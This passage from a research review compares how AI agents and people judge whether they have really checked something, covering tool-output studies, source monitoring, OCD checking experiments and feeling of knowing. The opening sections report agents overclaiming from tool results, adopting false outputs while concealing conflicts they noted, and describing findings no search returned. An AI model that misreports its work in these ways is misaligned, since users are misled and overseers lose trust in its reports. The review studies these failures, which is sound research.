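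For the verifiers' column, Jeffries wrote a false answer for each case and asked three models whether the tool's output supported it. Jeffries used the same answer with both versions of the output, so only the output's wording could change the verdict.

| What the output left out | Agents overclaimed: limit hidden / stated | Verifiers accepted a false answer: limit hidden / stated |
|---|---|---|
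| How much text the tool had searched | 100% / 8% | 30 of 30 / 0 of 30 |
| That there were more results | 62% / 0% | 30 of 30 / 0 of 30 |
| That a page number was an estimate | 100% / 20% | 30 of 30 / 0 of 30 |
| Whether a number referred to a document or a page scan | 100% / 94% | 18 of 30 / 14 of 30 |

The agents were more at fault in some of the four rows than in others. The output that read "Searched the FULL text" also included a statement that the agent could report the term as absent from the transcript. An agent with no other source would have had little way to know this was wrong. "Found 20 document(s)" leaves open whether there are more, and 38% of answers did not claim a total for the whole archive. The other 62% gave the number of results returned as the number that exist.

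In the last row, the user wanted the number of a page scan, but the output contained only a document number. Even when the output labelled it as a document number, only 7 of 120 answers correctly said that there was no scan number. This failure is harder to excuse because the agents had the information they needed and still gave the wrong kind of number.

The clearer versions also included instructions, such as not to tell the user that a term was absent, so disclosure alone may have a smaller effect. Jeffries also chose cases with known faults, so the rates don't show how common such faults are. Stating a limit in a tool's description is not always enough. In *WorkBench Revisited* (2026), a search tool returned at most five results, and its description included this limit. When five calendar events came back, models still assumed there were no others and stopped searching.

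A second model is little help if it reads the same output. Jeffries had other models judge 46 false answers that agents had written. The judges accepted the answers 96% of the time when asked whether they were supported, and 98% of the time when asked whether they were correct. When given the missing facts, the judges still accepted 61% as supported, but they rejected every answer when asked about correctness.

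Commercial services can also fail without an error message. Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *SilentProbe*, queried a people-search service for vice presidents at companies of a certain size. The term "vp" returned 28,417 people and "vice_president" returned none, with no error message either time. When models ran into such failures, they noticed the problem in 12% of cases. In 41% they told the user there were no matches, and in 12% they invented a figure. Some of the researchers work for the company whose service they used to reach these tools.

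### Wrong results and doubts that go unreported

A tool can also return false information. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that studied work reports, altered the outputs of three tools. For example, they rewrote search results to name Olaf Scholz, the former chancellor, as Germany's current one. Across 14 models, the agent's final answer repeated the false content in 68.0% of cases for web search, 40.1% for document summaries written by another model, and 35.5% for code execution.

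Relying on a tool is often sensible, so the researchers looked separately at questions the models had answered correctly without one. The models still adopted the false result in 56.4%, 26.8% and 33.5% of these cases. Most of the 14 models were small or mid-sized, but GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.6 also adopted about half of the false search results on a smaller set of questions.

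These agents did check, but the check misled them. The Qwen reasoning models, at least, often noted a conflict in their reasoning and left it out of their answers. When the two Qwen models gave a false result from the code tool as their answer, their reasoning mentioned a conflict in 88% and 96% of cases and contained the correct value in 73% and 64%. Two GPT models mentioned a conflict in 14% of cases or fewer, though the researchers could see only summaries of their reasoning. Across all the models' search and code runs in which the answer repeated false content, only 4.2% of answers included a warning to the user.

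The researchers also trained linear probes on three models' hidden states just after the code tool returned its result. The probes separated correct results from altered ones almost perfectly, with AUROCs of 0.993 to 1.000. Simple text features might explain some of this, since the alterations reversed the sign of half the results. The probes also detect whether a result is wrong, not whether a check took place. Steering along the difference between correct and altered results generally made the models adopt fewer false results, but only Qwen3-30B clearly became more accurate. Strong steering made all three models less accurate even when the result was correct.

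Models may be more likely to adopt a false claim when it comes from a tool, but the evidence is mixed. For code, six models adopted 40.2% of false outputs when they came from the tool and only 1.8% when the user supplied them. However, these conditions also differed in whether the model could use tools, and for search results the rates were nearly equal. In Bronder's earlier experiment, Claude Opus 5 adopted a false note in 14 of 24 trials when it came back as a tool result, and in 15 of 24 when the result also carried a label marking it as unchecked, so the label gave no clear protection. In a later version that told the model about the notes in advance, it adopted 57 of 60 from a tool and 60 of 60 from plain text, so the model did not need the tool format to adopt them.

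### "I ran a search" and "I established it"

Many agents behave as if looking for a record were enough, even when they don't find it. Lin and colleagues removed one decisive record from 43 tasks and reran three of their setups. The agents acted less often than before, but still did so in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had queried the tool that should have held the record. This is consistent with agents counting a query as a check whatever it returns, although they may not have noticed that the record was missing.

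The agents acted less often when the requester said that the missing record had already been checked and was satisfactory. They acted in 6, 10 and 6 of the 43 tasks with this assurance, compared with 23, 20 and 23 without it. The assurance may have drawn their attention to the missing record.

Agents that test their own work face a related problem, because their tests may be too weak to find errors. Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, studied ten agents working through a command line. After completing a solution, the agents checked it in 99.53% of runs, but they caught only 61.43% of the wrong solutions. Of the solutions that passed, 51.52% were correct. If an agent reported such a solution as "tested and working", it would have run the test as claimed, but the solution would be wrong nearly half the time.

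Some models report finding things when the search returned nothing. *Search Engines Never Say No* (Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran, 2026) tested agents with a search tool that could return a message saying it had no reliable results. Search-R1, a small model trained to search and rewarded only for matching the right answer, wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius" after four such messages. That is true in *Hamlet*, but no search had returned it. In 72% of Search-R1's wrong answers after these messages, its reasoning described a finding it had never seen. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 also kept answering. They declined only 3.2% of the time and answered 39% of the questions correctly from memory. Their answers are weaker evidence of confusion, because the task asked for a short final answer and they had no reason to say where it came from.

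Requiring a model to state whether a tool call succeeded can make its reports much more honest. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues, 2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, an older model, with tools that never returned a usable value. When the tool's response was marked as an error, the model always reported the failure honestly. When the response was marked "ok" but the value was blacked out, 45.3% of its reports were dishonest, meaning that it either stated a value or gave a false reason for withholding one. The researchers then added an instruction to write whether the retrieval was OK or FAILED before answering. Across all types of failure, dishonest reports fell from 14.10% to 0.87%, and the declarations were accurate more than 99% of the time. The model could tell a usable result from an unusable one, but often did not apply the distinction until it had to state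 it. The tool's response was still in its context, so it did not have to remember anything to do this.

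## How people tell whether they have checked

A person who leaves the house and wonders whether the stove is off has no log to reread, so they can either go back and look or rely on their memory of having looked. Psychologists class judgments based on that memory under metamemory, people's knowledge of their own memory. Metamemory also includes the feeling of knowing, a sense that one knows an answer before producing it.

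### Memories without labels

In 1993, Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay broadened Johnson and Raye's 1981 account of reality monitoring into the source monitoring framework, which covers judgments about where any memory came from. On this account, people infer a memory's source from what the memory contains, because it carries no label giving the source. In *Monitoring what is real* (2017), which Johnson co-wrote, Garrison, Bond and colleagues describe several kinds of feature people can use: the time and place of the event, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of mental operations such as reasoning. For instance, someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures may conclude that they heard it on the radio.

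On average, memories of perceived events contain more sensory detail and context, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of the mental effort of imagining them. Suppose someone remembers turning off a stove. If they also remember the click of the knob and a dog barking outside, they probably did it. If they mainly remember telling themselves to do it before leaving, they may be remembering a plan.

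People may weigh such features quickly, or compare the memory with similar earlier ones. Sometimes they reason more deliberately. For example, a train ticket in a coat pocket can make a person more sure that they took a trip, and a companion who remembers the day differently can make them less sure.

Judgments about where a memory came from also differ in which sources a person has to tell apart. *Testing continuum models of psychosis* (Garrison, Moseley and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes judgments between two outside sources, between an outside source and one's own mind, and between two things one produced oneself, such as a sentence spoken aloud and one only thought. The question "Did I check the stove, or only think about it?" involves the last two kinds, because turning the knob is the person's own act but the knob's position is something they see.

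### The errors this predicts

If people infer a memory's source from its features, they should make more mistakes when an imagined event has the features of a real one. Garrison, Bond and colleagues cite an experiment in which people heard some words from a speaker and imagined others. Later, they were more likely to claim they had heard an imagined word if they had imagined it in the speaker's voice rather than their own. People who had lost a label for the source would also make mistakes, but we would not expect those mistakes to depend on the imagined voice.

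People's beliefs about their own memory also affect where they think a word came from. Someone who assumes they would remember coming up with a word tends to credit an unfamiliar word to somebody else, even if nobody said it. Psychologists call this the "it had to be you" effect.

Garrison, Bond and colleagues gave 45 people familiar word pairs such as "Laurel and Hardy". The participants either saw or heard the whole pair, or got only the start and supplied the second word themselves. Then they said the pair aloud or in their heads. In the test, they got the first word and had to say whether the second had been presented or imagined, or whether the pair was new. Researchers have since given language models a word-pair task too.

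Participants judged the source less accurately when they heard the pairs than when they read them on a screen. The researchers had expected this, because a word in inner speech resembles a heard word more than a printed one. Participants were also more accurate about pairs they had said aloud than about pairs they had only thought, which suggests that speaking left extra clues. They mistook imagined words for presented ones more often than the reverse. The corresponding error with the stove is to mistake an imagined look at the knob for a real one.

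### Remembering one's own acts

The title of Anderson's 1984 paper states the problem: *Did I Do It or Did I Only Imagine Doing It?* The framework suggests that the two can be hard to tell apart because the memories have much in common. A person who imagines turning a knob forms the same intention and pictures the same hand movement as one who turns it.

*Remembering That I Did It* (Koriat and Ben-Zur, 1988) considers how people keep track of which intentions they have carried out in everyday life. Someone who forgets having taken a pill may take another, and someone who wrongly remembers taking it will miss a dose. People could label each intention as done when they act, like crossing an item off a shopping list, or they could work out afterwards, from whatever they remember, whether they had acted.

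Goff and Roediger (1998) showed that later imagining can distort such memories. In a first session, people heard descriptions of simple actions, such as breaking a toothpick, and performed some of them. In a second session, they imagined performing various actions one, three or five times. When later asked about the first session, people were more likely to say they had performed an action they hadn't if they had imagined it more times. The source monitoring framework explains this simply, because each act of imagining can add sensory detail to a memory, and people treat sensory detail as evidence that something happened. If people relied instead on a label fixed at the moment of acting, the later imagining would have to overwrite that label to produce these errors.

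However, acting may leave a mark that imagining does not. According to one theory of movement, the nervous system copies each motor command and uses the copy to predict what the person will feel and hear. If the prediction matches the sensations, the person experiences the movement as their own. Garrison, Bond and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether this extends to thought, and that there is no direct evidence of such a comparison in hearing. The match also occurs during the act, so it could help with a judgment an hour later only if some trace of it remained in memory.

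### Checking a stove twenty times

Many people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) check the same thing repeatedly but remain unsure about it. One explanation was that they have poor memories. In *Repeated checking causes memory distrust*, van den Hout and Kindt (2003) tested whether checking itself could cause such doubt in people without OCD.

Participants used a computer mouse to operate a virtual gas stove with six rings. On each trial they turned on three of the rings, turned them off, and checked that they were off. After the first trial, they indicated which rings they had checked and rated how vivid and detailed their memory was and how confident they were in it. Half of them then repeated the routine with other combinations of rings until they had done 20 trials, while the other half did the same with virtual light bulbs. Both groups finished with the stove and answered the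 questions again.

Van den Hout and Kindt ran this experiment with 39 people and repeated it with 40. In a third experiment, with two groups of 20, they left out the first test, in case it had led the light-bulb group to pay attention to the last one. The results were the same.

In *Repeated checking really does cause memory distrust*, Radomsky, Gilchrist and Dussault (2006) moved the experiment to a real kitchen. Fifty students turned on, turned off and checked either an electric stove or a tap 19 times, and then everyone did a final check of the stove. They answered the memory questions in another room (Jarrett, 2006, *How anxious checking makes us doubt our memory*).

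Van den Hout, van Dis and colleagues (2017), in *OCD-like checking in the lab*, later pooled the results of 28 experiments of this type. The last column below gives their estimates, in standard deviations, of how much further each score fell after repeated checks of the same kind of object than after checks of a different one.

| Memory of the last check | Virtual stove (2003) | Real stove (2006) | Pooled effect |
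|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | No change | Fell | 0.34 |
| Vividness | Fell | Fell | 0.90 |
| Detail | Fell | Fell | 0.87 |
| Confidence | Fell | Fell | 0.89 |

Repeated checking makes memory slightly less accurate, but it reduces confidence far more. Single experiments were usually too small to detect the drop in accuracy, and only 3 of the 17 that allowed a comparison found a clear effect.

The usual accuracy score compares people's answers with the instructions, so someone who remembers the instructions can score perfectly without remembering what they did. Van den Hout and colleagues tested 88 students on a version of the task that recorded their actions. Depending on the group and the test, 78% to 94% correctly reported which rings or bulbs the program had told them to use, but only 41% to 46% had checked exactly those. The researchers suggest that people were careless because mistakes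 had no consequences for them. Whatever the reason, the evidence that memory of the act itself stays nearly intact is weaker than the early papers suggested.

The experiments also tested whether people remembered which knobs they had checked, and everyone knew they had just checked something. Patients often have a more basic doubt about whether they shut the door at all.

### Why more checking can mean less certainty

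Van den Hout and Kindt attribute the loss of confidence to familiarity. Repeated checks make the stove familiar, and people process familiar things by category ("ring off") and notice less of how they look. This makes their memory of the check less vivid and detailed, so they trust it less.

Several findings support this explanation. In the 2017 experiment, people got faster with practice, mostly in the first ten or so trials, as one would expect if checking was becoming automatic. *Exploring the boundaries of memory distrust from repeated checking* (Coles, Radomsky and Horng, 2006) found that people who had repeatedly checked a real stove relied more on knowing that they had checked than on remembering the event. A second study by the same group found this change after relatively few checks. The doubt also seems confined to memory. In *Repeated checking causes distrust in memory but not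 in attention and perception* (Dek, van den Hout and colleagues, 2010), the 70 healthy participants still trusted what they were seeing after repeated checks.

Repeated checking may not be necessary to make people distrust their memory. In an experiment with 113 people, *Further Evidence That Repeated Checking Leads to Reduced Memory Confidence* (2013) found that repeatedly using an object without checking it also had this effect. This fits the explanation, since use also makes an object familiar.

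Another explanation is that fear narrows attention. A person worried about a fire may concentrate on the danger and take in little else. Fear could contribute to the effect in patients, but it can't be necessary, because the effect also appears with virtual light bulbs, which pose no fire risk.

Both explanations imply that people who take in more detail should stay more confident. *Attentional Focus During Repeated Checking Influences Memory But Not Metamemory* (Ashbaugh and Radomsky) tested this with 130 students and 30 checks of a real stove. Some students were told to attend only to what they were doing, and others to notice the rest of the room as well. The second group remembered more accurately but was no more confident. Attempts to restore confidence by changing how the objects looked were also inconclusive, according to *Perseveration causes automatization of checking behavior in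 obsessive-compulsive disorder*. The link between familiarity and doubt is well established, but how one leads to the other is less well established.

Repeatedly imagining a check can also make people less confident in their memory of imagining it. Radomsky and Alcolado, in *Don't even think about checking*, had 62 students either check a real stove ten times or sit facing away from it with their eyes closed and vividly imagine checking it ten times. Every student then did one more check of each kind. Students became less confident in their memory of the last check of the kind they had repeated, but not of the other kind. They knew which kind of check each question was about, so the experiment doesn't show whether they would have confused the two.

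People's confidence in a memory of checking follows how vivid and detailed the memory is, as one would expect if they use these features as evidence. If each check left a label in memory instead, they should be as confident after the twentieth check as after the first. Someone who has checked the stove twenty times can have excellent reason to believe it is off and still doubt it.

### One signal and a threshold

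The source monitoring framework deals mainly with memories, but people can also mistake something for real while they are imagining it. *The Generative Adversarial Brain* calls the ability to avoid this mistake "reality testing", to distinguish it from "reality monitoring", which applies to memories. Dijkstra and Fleming (2023), in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination*, propose that the brain adds together what a person sees and what they imagine, and treats the result as real if it is strong enough.

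Let X be the strength of the signal that a pattern on a screen produces, V the strength of the person's mental image of that pattern, and α the weight the brain gives to the outside signal. Dijkstra and Fleming compared three rules for P, the strength of the evidence that something is really there:

- Separation: P = X. Imagery has no effect.
- Subtraction: P = αX − V. The brain discounts whatever it is already imagining.
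- Mixing: P = V + αX. The same total also determines how vivid the mental image seems.

In each case the person judges the pattern real if P exceeds a threshold T. With α = 1 and T = 2.5, an image of strength 2 stays below the threshold by itself under the mixing rule. If a faint matching pattern of strength 1 appears, the total is 3 and the person judges the pattern real. If the faint pattern has a different orientation, the two signals are not added together and neither reaches 2.5.

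To test these rules, Dijkstra and Fleming asked people online to imagine a tilted grating of stripes while watching visual noise. On the tenth and last trial, a real grating gradually appeared without warning. Each person had only one such trial, because people who know that a real pattern may appear start looking for one. Among the 272 people in the analysis, 41% judged the grating real when it matched the one they imagined, compared with 25% when it was perpendicular. Among those shown a matching grating, the people who judged it real also rated their mental image as more vivid (3.12 against 2.16 on a five-point scale). Only the mixing rule predicts both results.

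In the first experiment, people may have rated the vividness of the real grating by mistake. Dijkstra and Fleming therefore ran a second experiment, with 339 people, in which they never showed a grating. People who wrongly thought they had seen one again reported more vivid imagery than the others did (2.80 against 2.29).

In the first experiment, people who mistook a real matching grating for imagination had reported more vivid images on earlier trials than those who judged it correctly. This fits the theory less easily, because if everyone had the same threshold, vivid imagers should be quicker to call things real. Dijkstra and Fleming suggest that vivid imagery makes it harder to set a good threshold, and that thresholds can move. They use the same idea to explain a 1910 experiment in which Perky projected faint pictures onto a wall where people were imagining the same objects, and none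 of them noticed the pictures. Hardly anyone expected a hidden projector then, so the participants may have required a very strong signal before calling it real. A threshold that can shift this much explains more results, but it also makes the theory harder to refute.

Brain imaging also supports this. Dijkstra and Fleming reanalysed scans of 35 people and found three regions that were more active when imagined objects were more vivid and when real ones were more visible. A classifier trained on either vividness or visibility could predict the other, but with only 52% to 53% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. More directly, a later study by Dijkstra, von Rein and colleagues (2025), *A neural basis for distinguishing imagination from reality*, found that judgments of reality followed the combined strength of activity from imagery and perception in the fusiform gyrus, a region on the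 underside of the brain. Fluctuations in this activity predicted when people would confuse imagery and perception. A commentary by Nakamura and Lau (2025), *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence*, describes higher brain regions as monitoring this signal.

Michigan Public's *In the brain, objects seen and imagined follow the same neural path* (2026) describes research in which Wadia and colleagues recorded single neurons that responded when people saw an object, then asked those people to imagine it. About 40% of the neurons became active again, with roughly the same strength. This counts against the theory if "strength" means how hard each neuron fires. If it means the total across the region, imagery would still be weaker, because more than half of the neurons did not become active again.

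Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality (Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming, 2024), so they cannot substitute for a judgment about whether something was real.

### Where the two accounts come apart

Much of the evidence fits both accounts. Vividness is one of the features in the source monitoring framework, so a vivid image would also mislead people who infer reality from features. A theory based on strength could likewise explain why repeated imagining creates false memories (it strengthens the memory) and why repeated checking creates doubt (it weakens the memory).

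The accounts are also similar in form. A simple version of source monitoring would have a person compute

score = a × sensory detail + b × context − c × remembered effort

and judge the event real if the score is high enough. Setting b and c to zero leaves a threshold on a single kind of strength. The main disagreement is therefore whether anything else counts.

There is good reason to think that people use more than a memory's strength to judge whether an event was real. Garrison, Bond and colleagues cite evidence that people separate real events from imagined ones more accurately when the imagining took more mental work. Remembering that effort can therefore count as evidence that an event was imagined, which strength alone cannot explain. Strength also does not easily explain how people judge some present experiences. The review *Imagery* points out that people can vividly imagine impossible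 objects without believing in them, and that they can often move a mental image just by willing it, which they cannot do with real objects.

Control isn't a sure sign of imagination either. In *Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?*, Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea (2026) note that some images come to mind unbidden, and that people also direct their attention deliberately when they look at real things. They conclude that the brain needs a flexible process that combines cues such as sensory richness and control. Dijkstra and Fleming, who both worked on the strength account, have thus moved closer to the view that the brain uses several features to infer whether something is real or imagined. In *A neuronal basis for mental imagery*, they write that how the brain does this is still unknown.

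The memory experiments are more relevant to someone wondering about the stove. The evidence for the strength account comes largely from experiments in which people judged faint stripes moments after seeing them, and nobody in those experiments had to remember something they had done.

### Label, inference or threshold

These accounts suggest three ways in which any system could tell whether it has checked something.

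A system could store a label when it checks something, recording the check and its result. Later, it could read the label to tell whether it had checked. This method fails if the label is lost or was false from the start, but how vivid or routine the check was makes no difference. A person who ticks a box on a list by the door has this kind of label on paper. There is little evidence that people's memories contain one.

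People could infer whether they have checked something from features of what they remember. On this account, memory holds no separate record that a check took place, but a check leaves traces that other events usually lack, and people treat these traces as evidence. They will be right as long as checks leave these traces and other events don't. They can mistake a detailed rehearsal for a check, or doubt a real check that left few traces.

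Or the system could apply a threshold to the signal's strength alone. Anything that strengthens the signal then makes "I checked" more likely, whether it is a real look at the knob or a vivid thought of one. The system doesn't weigh signs that the event was imagined, so they can't offset a strong signal.

An experimenter can tell the three apart by changing the qualities of the memory while keeping what happened the same. If the system reads a label, its answer should not change. If it infers, extra sensory detail should make it more likely to say that it checked, and extra signs of imagining should make it less likely. If it uses a threshold, its answer should change only when the overall strength crosses that threshold.

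## Feeling of knowing in people and in language models

People can remember having checked something, but to decide whether they need to check at all, they often rely on the feeling of knowing. Someone who can't recall a colleague's surname may still be sure they know it, and keep trying to remember it instead of opening the staff list.

Hart (1965), in *Memory and the feeling-of-knowing experience*, tested how accurate this feeling is in two experiments, with 22 and 16 people. Participants tried to answer general-knowledge questions, such as "Which planet is the largest in our solar system?" When they missed one, they predicted whether they would recognise the answer, then chose from options such as Pluto, Venus, Earth and Jupiter. Their predictions were fairly accurate.

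Dozens of similar experiments followed. *Accuracy of Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments for Predicting Perceptual Identification and Relearning* (Nelson, Gerler and Narens, 1984) describes the usual accuracy as above chance but "far from perfect". In one of the paper's own experiments, 32 students ranked questions they had missed by how likely they thought they were to recognise the answer. The gamma between ranking and recognition was 0.29, which means about 65 of every 100 untied pairs were in the right order. Some of the errors come from the test, since people can also pick the right option by luck or by ruling out the others.

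### Where the feeling comes from

Hart proposed that people have an internal monitor that detects whether an item is in memory, even when they can't retrieve it. *How Do We Know That We Know?* (Koriat, 1993) compares this monitor to a computer's directory, which lists the files on a disk without opening them. According to Hart, such a monitor would be useful because people could stop searching their memory for items it didn't find and get the information elsewhere, and wouldn't need to look up items it did find.

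Other psychologists think people infer that they know something from indirect signs. In *What Determines Initial Feeling of Knowing?*, Reder and Ritter (1992) argue that an early feeling of knowing comes from familiarity with the question. They showed people a series of arithmetic problems, repeating some many times. People's quick judgments of whether they knew an answer depended on how familiar the terms of the problem were, not on whether they knew the answer. On this account, someone who has often seen 23 + 18 might briefly feel that they know the answer to 23 × 18. *Knowing we know before we know* later combined this task with recordings of brain activity.

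Schwartz and Metcalfe, in *Cue Familiarity but not Target Retrievability Enhances Feeling-of-Knowing Judgments*, used word pairs to test whether the feeling of knowing depends on the cue (the first word) or the answer (the second). When people generated the second word themselves instead of reading it, they recalled it better but had no stronger feeling of knowing. When they had earlier rated the cue for pleasantness, the feeling grew stronger but recall did not improve. If the feeling came from detecting the answer in memory, it should have grown stronger in the first case and not in the second.

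In Koriat's account, people judge whether they know an answer by trying to retrieve it and noticing how much comes to mind and how easily. They can't directly tell whether what comes to mind is correct, so wrong fragments should also strengthen the feeling of knowing.

To test this, Koriat showed 30 students strings of four consonants, such as FKDR, for one second each. After about 18 seconds of naming ink colours, the students reported as many letters as they wanted. They earned a point for each correct letter, but nothing if any letter was wrong. They then rated their chance of picking the string out of a set of eight, and tried to pick it out.

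| Letters reported, right or wrong | Mean feeling of knowing (0 to 100) | Recognised the string |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17.9 | 11.6% |
| 1 | 20.8 | 53.2% |
| 2 | 40.1 | 51.2% |
| 3 | 63.7 | 69.7% |
| 4 | 87.6 | 90.0% |

Koriat then compared reports with the same number of correct letters. Those with more wrong letters came with a stronger feeling of knowing in 19 of 20 comparisons, but with worse recognition in 15 of 19. The feeling still predicted recognition, with an average gamma of 0.55, because 88.8% of the letters students reported were correct. When most of what comes to mind is right, people can judge fairly well whether they know something just from the amount.

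In two trials, a student reported four wrong letters that exactly matched the string from the previous trial. The average feeling of knowing in these trials was 90. Two cases are not much evidence, but they show how a strong feeling of knowing can accompany a mistake about where the remembered letters came from.

*Dissociating Knowing and the Feeling of Knowing* extended the result to general-knowledge questions. The feeling of knowing was stronger for questions that tend to bring answers to mind, whether or not people could recognise the correct one. Koriat and Levy-Sadot (2001) combine the two accounts in *The Combined Contributions of the Cue-Familiarity and Accessibility Heuristics*. They propose that familiarity affects the feeling early, and that what comes to mind affects it later, but only if the question is familiar enough.

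### From the feeling to a decision

Nelson and Narens (1990) describe how a feeling of knowing could guide behaviour. They divide thinking into an object level, which does the remembering, and a meta-level, which oversees it. *Metacognition*, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, explains that the meta-level contains a model of the object level. The meta-level receives information about the current activity (monitoring) and sends commands back down (control). The feeling of knowing comes from monitoring, and continuing or abandoning a search is an act of control.

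In line with this scheme, Nelson and colleagues found that people searched longer before giving up on questions for which they later reported a stronger feeling of knowing. This held only when people offered no answer, and the relation was absent or reversed when they guessed wrongly. It is also unclear whether the feeling prolongs the search, because a longer search gives more fragments time to come to mind, and these could strengthen the feeling.

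For a language model agent, control would mean choosing whether to answer, reason for longer or call a tool.

### Early evidence from language models

Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained models to estimate the probability that they could answer a question correctly, which they called P(IK), for "I know". The estimates were informative, though less well calibrated on kinds of question that this training had not covered. P(IK) rose when the researchers put a relevant document in the context, which is sensible because the model could then read the answer. A high P(IK) could therefore reflect either a fact learned in training or one the model had just been given.

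Later researchers looked for related signals inside models. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2025) split models' hidden states into many separate features. Some features were active for names of people or films that the model had facts about, and others for unfamiliar names. Steering with these features could make a model refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones, so the features affect behaviour.

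Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, and features for known names suppressed this refusal. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave one he had not written. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the refusal even though the model lacked the answer, which resembles Reder's account of people.

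### A yes/no score

Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, study the judgment more directly. They ask a model "Can you answer this question correctly?" and calculate

J = P(yes) / [P(yes) + P(no)].

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.6 and "no" a probability of 0.2, J is 0.75. The AUROC measures how well J separates questions the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. Fu and colleagues call J a functional feeling of knowing but do not claim that the model has any experience. J predicts whether the model will produce the right answer, whereas Hart's participants predicted whether they would recognise an answer they had failed to produce.

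Fu and colleagues used causal tracing, a kind of activation patching, to find where the judgment forms. They corrupted the words that name the subject of the question, which disrupted the judgment. They then restored the original hidden states one layer at a time and measured how much the judgment recovered. In Qwen2.5 models of several sizes, restoration had the strongest effect about two-thirds of the way through the network. Earlier work had located factual recall about one-third of the way through.

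When the 7B model was tested on 40 questions, the peak stayed at layer 20 or 21 of 28 under six versions of the yes/no prompt. Fu and colleagues caution that the location still depends on the prompts and the intervention. Other yes/no questions might also produce a late peak, as the model forms its reply. In the 14B model, the late signal appeared both when the judgment was right and when it was wrong, so it does not simply reflect correctness.

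### Learning facts without learning that one knows them

If J came from something like a directory of stored facts, teaching a model new facts should also update the directory. Fu and colleagues fine-tuned seven models on new facts. All seven answered more questions correctly, but AUROC fell in six. In Qwen2.5-3B, accuracy rose from 39% to 51% while AUROC fell from 0.739 to 0.519, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing. In the other five, AUROC fell by only 0.016 to 0.042, and some of those falls may be noise.

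The result was clearer in a second experiment with Qwen2.5-7B. Ordinary fine-tuning raised accuracy on the questions it covered from 68.0% to 87.4%, but lowered AUROC on them from 0.702 to 0.458, and on questions it did not cover from 0.688 to 0.519. Three more runs with somewhat different settings ended at an AUROC of about 0.63, so the size of the fall varies.

Park, Meyerson and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know*, found a similar gap using facts about fictional events that the model could not have seen before. Training raised a small Qwen model's accuracy on these facts from 1.45% to 51.64%. But its d′, which measures how well its "yes, I know" responses distinguished right answers from wrong ones, stayed low, at 0.23 before training and 0.20 after. The researchers then rewarded the model for correctly judging its own knowledge of ordinary trivia.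 Its d′ on the fictional facts rose to 0.65, although it had never been trained to judge whether it knew them.

Fu and colleagues also trained the judgment separately, using versions of the model saved at several points while it learned the facts. This raised AUROC on new questions to 0.770, and further training raised it to 0.809. An existing method had reached 0.810 on the original model, so the new training mainly restored what the judgment had lost while the model learned the facts. The judgment also needed retraining as the model learned more. After two more rounds of new facts, its AUROC fell from 0.798 to 0.754 without retraining but stayed near 0.80 with it.

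### Sure of a consistent mistake

Koriat's account predicts that a wrong answer can produce a strong feeling of knowing if it comes to mind easily. To look for a counterpart in models, Fu and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each of 5,000 trivia questions and kept the 1,149 questions on which all 16 were wrong. They measured consistency as the share of the 16 answers that matched the most common one.

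| Consistency of the wrong answers | Questions | Mean J |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 840 | 0.413 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 178 | 0.486 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 71 | 0.571 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 29 | 0.591 |
| 0.8 to 1.0 | 31 | 0.808 |

Since the model was always wrong on these questions, differences in accuracy cannot explain the rise. The overall correlation was a modest 0.24, and the top group contains only 31 questions. On some of those, the model might have been right and the answer key incomplete.

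People's confidence in an answer follows a similar pattern. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) proposes that people bring several considerations to mind and become more confident the more these favour the same answer. Their confidence therefore reflects how likely they are to give the same answer again, which can differ from how likely it is to be right.

The idea grew out of a puzzling result from a study in which Koriat asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages they didn't know with their English equivalents, such as "deep" and "shallow". Their accuracy rose from 53.6% for wild guesses to 65.9% for their most confident matches. In a later study, Koriat included many pairs that most people matched wrongly, and on these people were more confident in the wrong matches than in the right ones. *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (Koriat, 2008)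 found the same reversal for general-information questions, and *When Reality Is Out of Focus* (Koriat, 2018) found it again across its 16 experiments.

The similarity has limits. Koriat measured people's confidence in an answer they had chosen, while J comes before the answer. Fu and colleagues ran this analysis only on a model they had trained to judge itself. They did not compare it with an untrained model, so they cannot say whether the training created the link with consistency or the link was already there. They do not claim that people and models arrive at the judgment in the same way.

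### Answers a model has but cannot produce

Hart's participants could often recognise answers they had failed to recall. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for such gaps in 13 language models. They counted a fact as encoded if the model could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage leading up to it. They also asked about the same fact in other ways, including by reversing the question. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% without reasoning first. Across the models, reasoning let them recall 40% to 65% of the encoded facts they could not recall directly.

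Calderon and colleagues compare this with the tip-of-the-tongue state, in which a person knows a word but can't produce it. People in that state often find the word when they hear its first sound. Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, gave 16 open models a similar cue, the first token of the correct answer. For answers at least two tokens long, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors, depending on the model. A random first token made the models less accurate.

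The correct first token also reveals part of the answer, so it may just help a model guess. Sok and colleagues therefore compared correct beginnings with wrong ones of the same answer type to which the model had assigned equal probability. Models continued the correct beginnings more confidently, but rarely found those beginnings without help.

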